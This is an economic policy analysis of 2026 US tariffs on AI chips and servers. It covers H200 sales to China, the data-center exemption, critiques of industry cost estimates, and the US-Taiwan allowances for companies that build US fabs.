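A chip shipped directly from Taiwan to a data center in Malaysia incurs no US duty because it never enters the United States. Most chips that stay in the United States either fall outside the tariff's bands or have an exempt use. The tariff therefore applies mainly to covered chips that enter the country and then leave. Companies would have no commercial reason to route chips this way if US export rules did not require it.

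The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and until last year it barred sales of the H200 there. In January 2026, alongside the tariff, the Commerce Department began to review license applications for such chips case by case. White & Case lists four conditions. The chip must be in sufficient supply in the United States, and making it for China must not take foundry capacity away from similar or better chips for US users. The buyer must have adequate security procedures, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chip.

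The testing rule is what triggers the tariff. Trump had already said that the government would take 25 percent of the sales. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the government collects the money when the chips come in. An H200 on its way to a Chinese buyer goes through these steps:

1. TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan.
2. Nvidia imports it into the United States and pays 25 percent of its declared value, because a buyer in China has no exempt use.
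3. The laboratory checks that the chip performs as specified.
4. Nvidia exports it to a licensed buyer.
5. The Chinese government decides whether the buyer can bring it into mainland China.

Companies that import goods and then export them can normally get back up to 99 percent of the duty, a refund called drawback. The proclamation rules out drawback for this tariff. It also fixes the tariff rate on covered chips when they enter a foreign-trade zone, a US site where companies can store and process goods before paying duty. A company therefore can't lower the duty on US sales by building the chips into a different product in the zone.

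### Sales, duty and who paid

Nvidia shipped its first H200s under the new licenses in the quarter ending July 26, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026). They made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's $89 billion in data-center revenue that quarter. In the next quarter, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion in licensed products from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. Those sales were 2.2 percent of its $107.6 billion in data-center revenue.

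On November 17 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's acting chief executive, told investors that the company had stopped shipping these products to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent.

If these sales were all H200s, and Nvidia declared the chips at the price its customers paid, it owed $600 million in duty for the quarter to October 25 and at most about $220 million for the quarter before. The true amount would be lower if the declared values were below the final prices, and higher if Nvidia also imported chips that it has not yet sold. Even $600 million is about half of 1 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue for that quarter.

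Nvidia told investors in its July report that it had been unable to pass any of the tariff on to its customers and did not expect to do so in the future. Its high margins allowed it to absorb the whole cost. If an H200 sells for $30,000 at Nvidia's usual gross margin of about 75 percent, a duty of $7,500 still leaves a gross profit of about $15,000.

But the sale is less attractive when memory and packaging are scarce, because Nvidia could use them for Blackwell chips and sell those without paying duty. So the tariff gives Nvidia a reason to serve China last. The tariff may have contributed to the halt in November, but the Chinese government had also restricted sales, which kept Nvidia from selling all the chips it had licenses for.

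Nvidia would not necessarily absorb a tariff on chips for US data centers too. Chinese officials were pressing companies to buy Chinese chips, which left Nvidia little room to raise its price, but US buyers face no such pressure. Nvidia says that its prices generally don't follow short-term changes in its costs, so it might not pass on a new tariff immediately. However, The Next Web reports that Nvidia has told customers that server prices will rise by more than 15 percent from early 2027, so it can charge more when demand is strong.

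### What happened to Chinese buyers

The Chinese government has done much more than the tariff to keep H200s away from Chinese companies. Washington approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. But about 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong in early November because Beijing had not approved large imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report. Several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. Beijing reportedly planned to allow in fewer than 200,000 for training models and wanted companies to run their models on Chinese chips where possible.

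The figure of 600,000 chips comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $30,000 each, the chips would be worth $18 billion, but Nvidia's licensed sales to China over the two quarters came to at most $3.3 billion. Nvidia or its distributors may still own most of the chips, some may have arrived by other routes, or the figure may be too high.

If it is correct, the H200s sitting in warehouses have the computing power of 600,000 H100s, because the two chips do arithmetic equally fast. Epoch AI's estimates imply that companies will sell about 33 million H100-equivalents this year, so the stockpile equals roughly a week of world sales. While the chips stay in storage, they also tie up enough HBM, by capacity, for nearly 300,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra accelerators.

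Chinese companies that want H200s sooner have turned to unofficial sellers. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, around three times the price a year earlier. Buyers were competing for the few chips that the US and Chinese governments had let through and for others that had arrived through intermediaries. The 25 percent tariff, which Nvidia itself paid, cannot explain an increase that large.

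ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weaker than the H200 and comply with US export limits. At list prices the order was worth over $35 billion, almost 15 times Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales in its best quarter. Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad, on chips that never pass through the United States. On November 16 the US government barred advanced US chips from foreign data centers that serve Chinese customers remotely, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

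The January arrangement probably increased China's computing power. The tariff made sales to China less profitable than they would have been under unrestricted trade, but without it the earlier ban would probably have remained, because Trump had made the 25 percent payment a condition of lifting it. The arrangement gave Chinese companies tens of thousands of H200s that they could not have bought legally under the ban. The gain for the world as a whole was smaller, because some of the memory and packaging in those chips might have gone into accelerators for other countries.

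### The effect on US data centers

Importers brought $143.2 billion worth of computer processing units into the United States in the first half of 2026 and paid little or none of the new duty on them, according to *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026), an article in the Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES. A 25 percent tariff on all of them would have come to $35.8 billion.

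Hsiao credits the data-center exemption for this. The exemption must have helped companies still buying H200 and MI325X chips, but the performance bands probably did more, since they exclude Blackwell. The $143.2 billion in imports probably also includes servers without accelerators. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how much duty the exemption saved, but good evidence that the tariff cost US data centers very little.

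Nvidia's sales show no sign of a slowdown either. Its data-center revenue rose 117 percent year over year in the quarter to July and 110 percent in the quarter to October. These figures cover customers worldwide and can't show what would have happened without the tariff. But even if 1 percent of the cost of new US computing power were taxable and buyers paid the whole tariff, their costs would rise by only 0.25 percent. In a market that grows 2.5-fold a year, that increase would cause a one-time delay of about a day.

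The tariff has also given chipmakers little reason to move production to the United States. A company that built H200s in Arizona would avoid the duty on US sales, but most US buyers don't pay it anyway. The threat of wider tariffs, with relief for companies that build US plants, is a stronger incentive.

### Costs for smaller operators

Some US companies do not qualify for any exemption. Suppose an insurer imports $30 million worth of H200 servers to process claims in its own 5-megawatt data center. The site is too small for the data-center exemption, and the insurer's revenue is too high for the startup exemption. The exemptions for consumer products and industry don't cover data centers. The insurer would owe $7.5 million in tariffs.

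Because the tariff is so narrow, the insurer could avoid it by importing Blackwell servers instead, or by renting computing power from a cloud company with a large site. The extra expense or inconvenience of this second choice could amount to much less than $7.5 million.

Paperwork affects more companies than the duty does. EY (2026), an accounting firm, advised importers to work out which of their products the tariff covers, keep records of how customers use them, and store exempt and taxable goods separately. Distributors have a particular problem because they may import a server before they know who will buy it. Compliance costs depend little on the size of the order. If they come to $100,000 a year, they add 1 percent to the cost of importing $10 million worth of chips a year, but 0.001 percent for a company importing $10 billion worth.

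### The review due on July 1

Large operators have more reason to worry about how the tariff may change. The proclamation required the commerce secretary to update Trump on the market for data-center chips by July 1, 2026, so that he could decide whether to change the tariff. The Commerce Department had not published the update when The Next Web's *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* came out, after the deadline. The proclamation did not require publication, so the secretary may have delivered the update privately. By late August, Hsiao was describing the exemption as open to change.

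This uncertainty can affect companies' plans even if the government never changes the tariff. A data center takes about two years to build, so a company has to commit to a site long before its chips arrive. If it plans to import $10 billion worth of accelerators in 2028 and sees a one-in-five chance of a 25 percent tariff on them, its expected extra cost is $500 million, or 5 percent of its chip budget. The company might plan a smaller site or choose another country. It might also try to import chips earlier, but while fabs are full it can do that only by getting them ahead of other customers.

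## Proposals to tax servers and chips bound for US data centers

Two proposals from the second half of 2026 could tax far more AI hardware than the January tariff does. One is a second round of Section 232 chip tariffs that would also cover servers. The other would put Section 301 tariffs on goods from 14 economies, including Taiwan and South Korea. Neither is in force, and the draft Section 301 rates for Taiwan exempt servers and chips.

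### A second round of Section 232 tariffs

In August, eight people familiar with the talks told Politico that the Trump administration was considering tariffs on products that contain chips, such as laptops, game consoles and data-center servers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers*, Commerce officials had indicated privately that the January exemptions, including the one for data centers, might not carry over. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favored letting each company import a quota of chips duty-free, based on how much US production it had committed to. Officials were also discussing a phase-in period, and the plan could still change substantially.

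Taxing all servers would matter much more than ending the data-center exemption, because most accelerators are outside the January tariff's performance bands. The United States imports more than 95 percent of its servers. In 2025 it bought $86 billion worth from Taiwan and $80 billion from Mexico, according to *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout*, a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Most published estimates of the plan's cost include a 25 percent rate, the same as in January.

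### The Section 301 rates proposed in November

On November 25, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR, 2026) found that 14 economies had unreasonable policies that led to "structural excess capacity" in manufacturing. It proposed maximum tariffs of 15 percent for Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Switzerland and the European Union, 20 percent for China and 35 percent for Vietnam, according to Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026). USTR has made no finding yet on Mexico, the second-largest source of US server imports. Written comments are due by January 5, 2027, and hearings start on January 25. USTR has not said when it will decide.

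Each economy has its own list of exempt goods. Taiwan's matters most for AI, since even South Korean HBM mostly reaches the United States inside accelerators that TSMC packages in Taiwan. 羅 (2026), in *301草案細節曝光 AI伺服器擬豁免*, went through the list by tariff heading:

| Goods from Taiwan | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Servers, processing units and storage units | Exempt |
| Circuit boards and other computer parts | Exempt |
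| Network switches and routers | Exempt |
| Processors, memory and other chips | Exempt |
| Power supplies, batteries, fans and heat exchangers | Exempt only for civil aircraft |

A complete AI server would therefore enter duty-free, while a power supply shipped separately to a US server factory would not. This repeats the mistake of the 1991 duty on laptop screens, which taxed the part but not the finished computer, although the amounts are much smaller. If separately shipped power and cooling parts made up 5 percent of a data center's cost, a 15 percent tariff on them would add 0.75 percent to the total. The increase might be even smaller, because USTR took existing Section 301 duties into account when it set the new rates. Taiwanese exporters already face a 10 percent Section 301 duty over forced labor, Focus Taiwan reported in July.

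The draft could still get worse for AI companies. USTR has kept an alternative tariff of up to 25 percent for Taiwan, though 三立新聞網's *美301調查豁免清單 台股14廠快筆記* reports that Taiwan's cabinet is confident its existing agreement with Washington will hold. USTR could also remove servers from the exempt list after the hearings. But importers are unlikely to pay both proposed tariffs on the same server, because the draft excludes goods that already fall under a Section 232 tariff.

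When the administration revised its tariffs on steel, aluminum and copper products in April 2026, it explicitly excluded accelerator boards and server racks. A tax on servers would be a clear change of policy, so the main risk to data centers comes from the Section 232 plan.

### How CCIA reached $900 billion

The most prominent estimate of what such a tax would cost comes from the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include companies that would pay it. In October, CCIA estimated in *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026) that such a tax would put at risk $900 billion of US data-center investment planned for 2027–2031, or about $180 billion a year. It described a 25 percent tariff on chips and servers as a 15.6 percent tax on data-center construction.

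The method goes back to CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers Would Cost the U.S. $90 Billion* (2026), published in June. CCIA took the share of data-center spending that goes to servers, storage and network equipment (78 percent), multiplied it by the share of that equipment the United States imports (80 percent), and assumed that buyers would pay almost the whole tariff:

rise in cost = 0.78 × 0.80 × 0.25 × 1 = 15.6 percent

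It then estimated how much planned spending each type of investor would cancel, move abroad or postpone beyond 2030:

| Investor | Share of planned spending | Share of it affected | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large cloud companies | 60% | 10% | 6% |
| Data-center developers and specialized AI cloud companies | 30% | 40% | 12% |
| Other companies | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| All investors | 100% | | 20% |

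For planned spending, CCIA started from McKinsey's projection of $2.7 trillion for 2025–2030 and removed one of the six years, leaving $2.25 trillion. Twenty percent of that is $450 billion, or $90 billion a year.

The October figure is twice as large because CCIA used a larger spending projection and moved the window forward a year. The 15.6 percent tax did not change. If the affected share is still 20 percent, $900 billion implies planned spending of $4.5 trillion. So the new figure reflects bigger building plans and contains no new evidence about how investors respond to tariffs. The June projection of $450 billion a year was too low, since Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta alone expect to invest more than $720 billion worldwide in 2026.

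The affected shares are the weakest part of the estimate. CCIA gives reasons for them but does not derive them from past investment decisions. It also counts a project that slips past the end of the five-year window as fully affected. If spending were spread evenly over the five years and every project started six months late, 10 percent of the spending would fall outside the window, even if no project were canceled. The 10 percent figure for large cloud companies could therefore reflect a six-month delay.

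CCIA's results for milder tariffs are also odd. It says a 10 percent tariff that exempted servers would raise costs by 1.9 percent and stop only the most fragile projects. Yet it estimates a loss of $16 billion a year, or 3.6 percent of planned spending, which is almost twice the percentage rise in cost. Under the full tariff, the loss is only 1.3 times the rise in cost. If many projects can absorb a small cost increase but not a large one, as CCIA argues, that ratio should be higher under the full tariff than under the milder one.

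CCIA counts each dollar of lost investment as a dollar of lost national output. It estimates that 65 cents of each dollar spent on a data center is income earned in the United States, then multiplies by 1.7 for further effects on the economy, which gives $1.10. This assumes that the workers and materials would otherwise be idle. Many would go to other projects, especially while electricians and transformers are scarce, so the claims about output and 474,000 jobs are less reliable than the investment figure.

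### Other estimates of the cost

CSIS estimated that chips make up about 54 percent of a data center's cost, and that a 100 percent tariff on all chips, including those inside other products, would add $1.44 trillion to the cost of a $2.7 trillion building program. At 25 percent, the same calculation gives an increase of 13.3 percent, a little below CCIA's figure. The two estimates are not independent, because CCIA funded the CSIS brief.

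The CSIS brief also contains an inconsistency. It says that the United States imports 60 percent of the chips it uses and that only those would become more expensive, but the $1.44 trillion equals a 100 percent tax on all the chips in the data centers. With 60 percent imported, the result at a 25 percent rate would be about 8 percent:

| Assumption | Taxed share of data-center cost | Rise in cost at a 25% rate |
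|---|---|---|
| CCIA: 80% of equipment imported | 62.4% | 15.6% |
| CSIS: all data-center chips taxed | 53.3% | 13.3% |
| CSIS: 60% of chips imported | 32.0% | 8.0% |

The 60 percent figure is an average for all chips, including those in cars and appliances, and is too low for AI data centers. The Next Web pointed out that CCIA's result depends most on the assumed 80 percent import share, which does not come from customs records. But customs records on servers suggest that 80 percent may be too low. If 95 percent of all equipment were imported, the cost would rise by 18.5 percent.

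Import data also support CCIA's June estimate that importers would pay about $70 billion a year in tax if nobody changed their plans. Hsiao reported that the United States imported $143.2 billion worth of computer processing units in the first half of 2026. At that pace, a 25 percent tariff would raise $72 billion a year. The main uncertainty is how much computing power a tariff on all servers would keep from being built.

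The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that opposes the tariff, modeled a 25 percent tax on $48.1 billion of imported chips, excluding those inside servers. ITIF's *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports* (2026) estimated that the tax would lower US economic growth by 0.19 percentage points in the first year and 0.60 points in the tenth. It does not answer how taxing servers and chips would affect the growth of AI computing power.

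The growing effect in that model seems to come from how ITIF treated depreciation. ITIF reports that the country's stock of computing and communications equipment would shrink by 13.8 percent in the first year under the tariff. This is exactly the result if 22.8 percent of a $396 billion stock wears out and $35.6 billion of imported chips is the only replacement. Without the tariff, the same calculation has $48.1 billion of replacements, and the stock still shrinks by 10.7 percent. Most of the modeled decline would therefore happen without a tariff, whereas actual investment in computing equipment is growing fast.

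ITIF's figure for buyers' response to prices is more useful. ITIF assumed that purchases fall by 1.15 percent for each 1 percent increase in price, slightly less than the 1.3 percent in a study it cites. At that rate, a 15.6 percent price increase would reduce purchases by 18 percent, close to CCIA's 20 percent. Both figures depend on buyers paying the whole tariff and being able to get as many chips as they can afford.

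### From a higher cost to a delay

Suppose a company has $10 billion for data centers and a unit of computing capacity costs $100 million, so the company can build 100 units. If the tariff raises the cost of a unit by 15.6 percent, to $115.6 million, the same budget pays for 86.5 units, or 13.5 percent fewer. To build all 100, the company would have to wait until its budget grows or chips become cheaper.

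If AI computing power doubles every *D* months, the earlier formula for the delay becomes

delay = *D* × log₂(1.156) ≈ 0.21 × *D*

With a doubling time of about nine months, as in recent chip sales, the delay is 1.9 months, or 58 days. If growth slowed to a doubling every 18 months, the same tariff would cause a delay of almost four months. The table applies the calculation to other versions of the tariff, using CCIA's estimates of the taxed share:

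| Tariff | Rise in cost | Delay at current growth |
|---|---|---|
| 25% on chips and servers | 15.6% | 58 days |
| 15% on chips and servers | 9.4% | 36 days |
| 10% on chips and servers | 6.2% | 24 days |
| 25%, servers exempt | 4.7% | 18 days |
| 10%, servers exempt | 1.9% | 8 days |

The 15 percent row shows roughly what would happen if USTR removed the exemption for servers and chips and set a similar rate for Mexico. If buyers reacted as strongly as CCIA expects and added 20 percent less computing power, the 25 percent tariff would cause a delay of about three months.

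These delays are short for a tax of this size because the market grows so quickly. A company would pay billions of dollars more and wait a few months longer for the same amount of computing power. This calculation doesn't support the claim in a 2025 article, *The Tariff Exemption Behind the AI Boom*, that the boom would be impossible if technology companies had to pay the tariffs that carmakers and homebuilders pay.

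### When a delay becomes slower growth

A permanent tariff reduces the computing power that companies add each year, but the delay need not get longer, because the tariff raises the cost of a unit only once, when it begins. If companies would have added 100, 250 and 625 units in three successive years, the tariff lowers these figures to 86.5, 216 and 541. The annual shortfall grows from 13.5 to 84 units, but it stays at 13.5 percent of what companies would have added, and additions still grow 2.5-fold a year.

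The delay does get longer if having less computing power this year leaves companies with less money next year. An AI company that has fewer chips may serve fewer paying customers, for example, and then order fewer chips. Suppose a 1 percent shortfall in this year's computing power lowers next year's budget by *f* percent. The delay then grows over several years toward

long-run delay = 1.9 months / (1 − *f*)

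If *f* is 0.5, the delay eventually reaches 3.8 months and stays there. The growth rate falls permanently only if *f* is 1, meaning that companies pay for all new chips from what the old ones earn. Yearly growth then drops from 2.5-fold to 2.16-fold, and by the fifth year companies add about half as much computing power as they would have without the tariff.

The true value is probably well below 1. CCIA attributes about 60 percent of planned spending to large cloud companies, which pay for data centers out of their operating income and can also draw on revenue from advertising, software or retail. Specialized AI cloud companies depend more on revenue from their chips and on lenders' confidence, so the tariff would have a larger long-term effect on them.

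A tariff could also slow growth, rather than only delay it, if chipmakers responded by building fewer fabs. But TSMC has far more orders than it can fill, so it has little reason to cancel a fab if a tariff lowers US demand by 10 or 15 percent. It might cancel one if the tariff took effect just as demand was weakening for other reasons.

### Who would pay while chips are scarce

CCIA assumes that sellers would pass nearly all of the tariff on to buyers, because the supply chain is concentrated and the United States has no domestic alternative. Buyers therefore couldn't avoid the tariff by switching to a US supplier, but sellers with high margins might still absorb some of it. CCIA cites Nvidia's 75 percent gross margin elsewhere in its analysis.

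Most companies that assemble servers couldn't absorb a 25 percent tariff because they earn little on each server, so Nvidia would have to charge them less for its chips. Suppose a server costs $100,000, of which $70,000 goes to Nvidia for chips that cost it $17,500. For the total to stay at $100,000 after the tariff, the declared price has to fall to $80,000. If Nvidia absorbed the whole $20,000 reduction, it would get $50,000 for the chips and still have a gross margin of 65 percent.

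Nvidia would probably not absorb the whole tariff, because it can sell to other countries instead. In the earlier example of a fixed world supply, US buyers paid about a quarter of the tariff. At that rate, a US data center would cost about 4 percent more instead of 15.6 percent more. US buyers would get about 6 percent fewer chips and reach each level of computing power about 24 days later.

Sellers could pass much more of the tariff on to buyers if buyers are willing to pay more than Nvidia and TSMC now charge, and the server price increases Nvidia has announced for 2027 suggest that they are. But as long as every chip is sold, the world gets the same number of chips no matter who pays the tariff. The 58-day delay for the whole country therefore applies only when money is the binding constraint. It is not in late 2026, but it could be by the time a phased-in tariff is fully in force.

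### Whether higher prices would put buyers off

Large companies may raise their budgets to cover the extra cost. The law firm Morgan Lewis suggested in *The Impact of US Tariffs and Trade Policy on Data Centers* (2025) that extra costs might not deter large firms pursuing an AI breakthrough but would be harder on those looking for cheaper options. For example, a cloud company that expects a $10 billion data center to earn $20 billion would still build it if the cost rose to $11.56 billion. The largest companies' spending grew rapidly while chips were scarce, which fits this view.

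CCIA cites data on servers from Mexico as evidence that prices are already rising too fast. Between 2019 and 2025, the number of digital processing units imported from Mexico fell 9 percent, while their average value rose three and a half times. In the first eight months of 2026, the number fell another 24 percent from a year earlier. CCIA warns that responding to higher prices with tariffs could set off a price spiral.

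But a unit in these statistics can be an ordinary server or an entire rack with 72 accelerators. AI chips keep getting cheaper for the performance they deliver, so the rising value per unit mostly reflects bigger and more capable machines. Buyers were also willing to spend much more, which fits poorly with CCIA's claim that a 15.6 percent increase would put off a fifth of planned investment.

Companies that borrow most of the money for a data center are less able to absorb higher costs. CCIA says developers typically expect annual returns of 11 to 19 percent on the money they invest themselves. Suppose a developer borrows $700 million for a $1 billion data center, invests $300 million of its own and expects to keep $45 million a year after paying the lenders, a return of 15 percent. If the cost rises by $156 million and the lenders won't lend more, the developer has to invest $456 million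 to earn the same $45 million a year. Its return falls to 9.9 percent, and it might cancel the project.

To keep its 15 percent, the developer would need to charge its customers another $23 million a year, which it may be able to do during a shortage. Some companies in CCIA's second group, such as Vantage, also mainly build and rent out powered buildings, and their tenants bring the servers. Those tenants, many of them large cloud companies, would then bear the tariff on the servers. CCIA's figure of 40 percent seems too high for such developers.

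Canceled projects also have less effect on total US computing power while chips are scarce. If a specialized cloud company drops an order for 50,000 accelerators, Nvidia can sell them to Microsoft or Google. The total falls only if no other US buyer has both the money and the data center space with power to run them. A tariff would therefore shift computing power toward the richest companies before it reduced the total.

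CCIA's 20 percent may also include projects that other problems would have delayed anyway. CCIA cites a Bloomberg report that almost half of the US data centers planned for 2026 face delays because infrastructure equipment is scarce. If a site has to wait a year for a transformer, a tariff that holds up its chips by two months doesn't make it open any later.

### Data centers abroad

CCIA names Canada, Ireland, the Nordic countries and the Gulf states as places where cloud companies might build to avoid a tariff on servers, partly because the largest cloud companies already have sites there. If suppliers pass on the full tariff, it adds $1.56 billion to the cost of a US data center that would otherwise cost $10 billion. Building in Canada instead saves money if the extra costs of construction, electricity and the delay from moving total less than $1.56 billion.

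Moving a data center abroad does not reduce the world's computing power. CCIA's 20 percent figure combines projects that investors would cancel, postpone or move, and CCIA does not say how many belong in each category. If half of the affected capacity moved abroad, the United States would lose 20 percent of its planned additions, but the world would lose at most half that amount. Relocation could temporarily increase the world total if chips in the United States were idle for lack of electricity while foreign sites had spare power.

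Foreign sites could not take very much, though. If the United States gets about 75 percent of new AI computing power and a tenth of that moves abroad, other countries' share would rise from 25 to 32.5 percent of the world total, an increase of 30 percent. They would need the extra power lines, buildings and permits within about two years, the time it takes to build a large site.

Companies would also keep some work in the United States for legal or security reasons, and they could not move data centers that are already under construction. A tariff would probably first affect sites planned for 2029 and later. That effect would be hard to reverse, because a company that has spent several billion dollars on a campus in Canada will keep filling it with new chips even if the United States later drops the tariff.

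### The administration's case

The administration wants tariffs mainly to bring chipmaking back. "Reshoring semiconductor manufacturing is a top priority for President Trump," White House spokesperson Kush Desai said in August (Oladimeji, 2026, *Trump Admin Considers Semiconductor Tariffs On Data Center Servers*). Desai also credited Trump's policies with hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in the industry. The argument for the Section 301 tariffs is that foreign subsidies keep factory output high and undercut US manufacturers (Stan, 2026, *US proposes new tariffs on 14 partners, including China and the EU*). China's foreign ministry called overcapacity a "false issue" (Stevenson, 2026, *List of Countries Hit By New Trump Tariffs*). The overcapacity claim conflicts with the current shortage of AI hardware, although it may fit older-generation chips better.

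There is a good argument for including data centers in a chip tariff. They are the fastest-growing buyers of leading-edge chips, so exempting them protects AI companies but removes most of the pressure the tariff is meant to put on chipmakers to build leading-edge fabs in the United States.

Supporters can also argue that the delay is worth accepting because the tariff protects against a disruption in Taiwan. If a war or blockade stopped chip production there for a year, AI companies would lose far more than two or three months of growth. But the tariff offers this protection only if it leads companies to build US plants that they would not have built otherwise, and if those plants can run without parts from Taiwan.

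CSIS found that US fabs take more than three years on average from permits to first production, about a year and a half longer than fabs in Taiwan. A tariff that began in 2027 would therefore tax data centers for years before any new fab could supply them. TSMC says it is already building in Arizona about as fast as it can.

Server assembly could move sooner, especially if the tariff applied to servers but not to the chips inside them. If chips make up 70 percent of a server's price, a 25 percent tariff on imported servers would let a US assembler spend 83 percent more than a foreign competitor on everything else (0.25 ÷ 0.30) and still match its price. CSIS expects this design to bring assembly to the United States, but over several years. In the meantime, the tariff would still tax most AI hardware, because about 80 percent of US chip imports arrive inside other products. It also would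 not increase the supply of computing power, because assembly is not what limits it.

ITIF would rather extend the 35 percent tax credit for chip plants through 2030, a policy that lowers the cost of a US fab without making chips more expensive for data centers. CSIS proposes exempting data-center chips for five years, then phasing in tariffs as US plants reach set levels of monthly wafer output. A company deciding today on a fab that will open in 2031 cares about the tariff in 2031 and later. A tariff announced now for that date could therefore encourage the same investment without taxing data centers before then, but chipmakers would have to believe that a later government would impose it. A tariff already in force is more convincing, which helps explain why Lutnick prefers to start one soon and let companies earn relief by committing to US production.

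## Tariff exemptions for companies that build chip plants in the United States

In a CNBC interview on September 2, 2026, Lutnick described the planned chip tariffs as "if you build here, you don't pay," according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026). Companies with a US plant could import a certain amount duty-free, while other companies would pay the tariff. The policy would combine a tariff with something like a subsidy. The United States has not yet imposed a broad chip tariff, but it has already promised Taiwanese companies exemptions from one.

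### Plans for an offset program

According to the January proclamation in the Federal Register, the commerce secretary recommended pairing the later, broader tariffs with an offset program that would lower the tariff for companies investing in US chip production or certain parts of its supply chain. Trump agreed only to consider this. Any wider tariff would need a new proclamation, according to White & Case. In September there was still no rate, start date or product list, iNews24 reported.

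The tariff on polysilicon, the purified silicon in wafers and solar cells, suggests how an offset program could work. The White House's *Adjusting Imports of Polysilicon and Its Derivatives into the United States* (2026) sets minimum import prices and adds a 15 percent duty on products such as ingots. The tariff, which took effect on December 4, also lets the commerce secretary approve companies' plans for US plants if construction starts by January 20, 2029, the day Trump's term ends.

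A company with an approved plan can import equipment and polysilicon products duty-free during construction, in volumes the secretary considers "commensurate" with its investment. The secretary can withdraw the benefit if the company falls too far behind on its plan, and customs can collect past duties in cases of fraud. The polysilicon tariff hardly affects AI chips, because a wafer contains about 130 grams of silicon, worth less than $3 at the minimum price of $21 per kilogram.

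### The January 2026 deal with Taiwan

On January 15 the offices that serve as unofficial embassies between the United States and Taiwan signed a memorandum on trade and investment. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Fact Sheet*, Taiwanese technology companies will make at least $250 billion of new investments in the United States. Taiwan will also provide at least $250 billion in credit guarantees, which are promises to repay lenders if a borrower can't. In return, Taiwanese chipmakers will get two allowances under any future Section 232 chip tariff:

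- While a company is building a US plant, it can import up to 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity duty-free.
- After it finishes the plant, it can import 1.5 times its new US capacity duty-free.

A company that is still building its U.S. plant pays a reduced rate on imports above its allowance. *美國「232調查」 鄭麗君：無人機獲15%不疊加為全球最低* (謝, 2026) reports that Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, said on November 26 that this rate would be 15 percent or lower, with no other duties added. That limit could be valuable, because ETtoday reported that Trump threatened Taiwan's chips with tariffs of 50, 100 or 200 percent in a September speech.

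The deal is not fully in force. After the memorandum, the two sides made a trade agreement, which Taiwan's legislature has to review, according to USTR's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*. The US Supreme Court then struck down the "reciprocal" tariffs that the agreement was meant to lower. In March, Taiwan was still waiting for the US government to say what would happen to the agreement, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan-U.S. trade deal still awaiting U.S. notification* (2026). Cheng now plans to send both texts to the legislature after the United States finishes its Section 301 process, 謝 reports. The Section 301 hearings don't begin until late January 2027.

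Ratification may not matter much for the chip terms. In May the US government announced the deal's lower Section 232 rates for goods such as car parts and backdated them to May 1, according to the Taiwanese broadcaster PTS. It could grant the chip allowances in the same way. But the two governments also have to agree on each company's quota. In June, Cheng asked the United States to settle the quotas and the list of exempt goods before imposing any chip tariff, and said that until then, "the later the better" for a tariff (CNA, *鄭麗君：美232半導體關稅定案前 擬先確認台廠優惠待遇*, 2026).

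### An example of the allowances

Suppose a Taiwanese foundry sells US customers 60,000 wafers a month at $20,000 each. It plans a US fab that can make 20,000 wafers a month, so its tariff-exempt allowance is 50,000 wafers a month during construction and 30,000 afterward. A 15 percent duty is $3,000 a wafer.

| Stage | Wafers made in the US per month | Wafers imported | Duty-free allowance | Taxed imports | Duty per year |
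|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No US fab | 0 | 60,000 | 0 | 60,000 | $2.16 billion |
| Fab under construction | 0 | 60,000 | 50,000 | 10,000 | $360 million |
| Fab finished, running at a quarter of capacity | 5,000 | 55,000 | 30,000 | 25,000 | $900 million |
| Fab running at full capacity | 20,000 | 40,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 | $360 million |

When the fab runs at full capacity, its own output makes up exactly for the smaller allowance. Until then, the foundry pays duty on more wafers than it did during construction:

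extra taxed wafers = (1 − *u*) × *K*

where *K* is the fab's capacity and *u* is the share of it in use. New fabs take time to reach full output, so a foundry would have a reason to keep its fab officially under construction for as long as possible, or to open it in stages.

A construction delay could cost the foundry even more. The larger allowance lasts only for an "approved construction period", and the fact sheet has no rule for plants that miss their deadline. If the government refused to extend the period, the foundry would owe duty on all 60,000 wafers, or $180 million a month. This is a realistic risk, since TSMC's second Phoenix fab is running at least a year behind its original schedule.

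### When building costs less than paying

For every wafer that a finished fab makes, the foundry avoids duty on 2.5 wafers: the one it no longer imports and 1.5 others. Building therefore costs less than paying the tariff if

extra cost of a US wafer < 2.5 × tariff rate × wafer price

With a 15 percent tariff and a wafer price of $20,000, US production is worthwhile if it adds less than $7,500 to the cost of each wafer. If a wafer costs $6,300 to make in Taiwan, which is in line with TSMC's margins, and 30 percent more in the US, the extra cost is $1,890, and any tariff above 3.8 percent would make the US fab worthwhile. Without the allowance for imports, the tariff would have to be above 9.5 percent. But if US wafers cost 127 percent more, the highest of the estimates based on TSMC's current margins, the extra cost is about $8,000 and the foundry would do better to pay the 15 percent tariff.

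These savings also depend on the tariff lasting. A foundry that decides now to build a fab that opens in 2030 would save much less if the next president ended the tariff in 2029.

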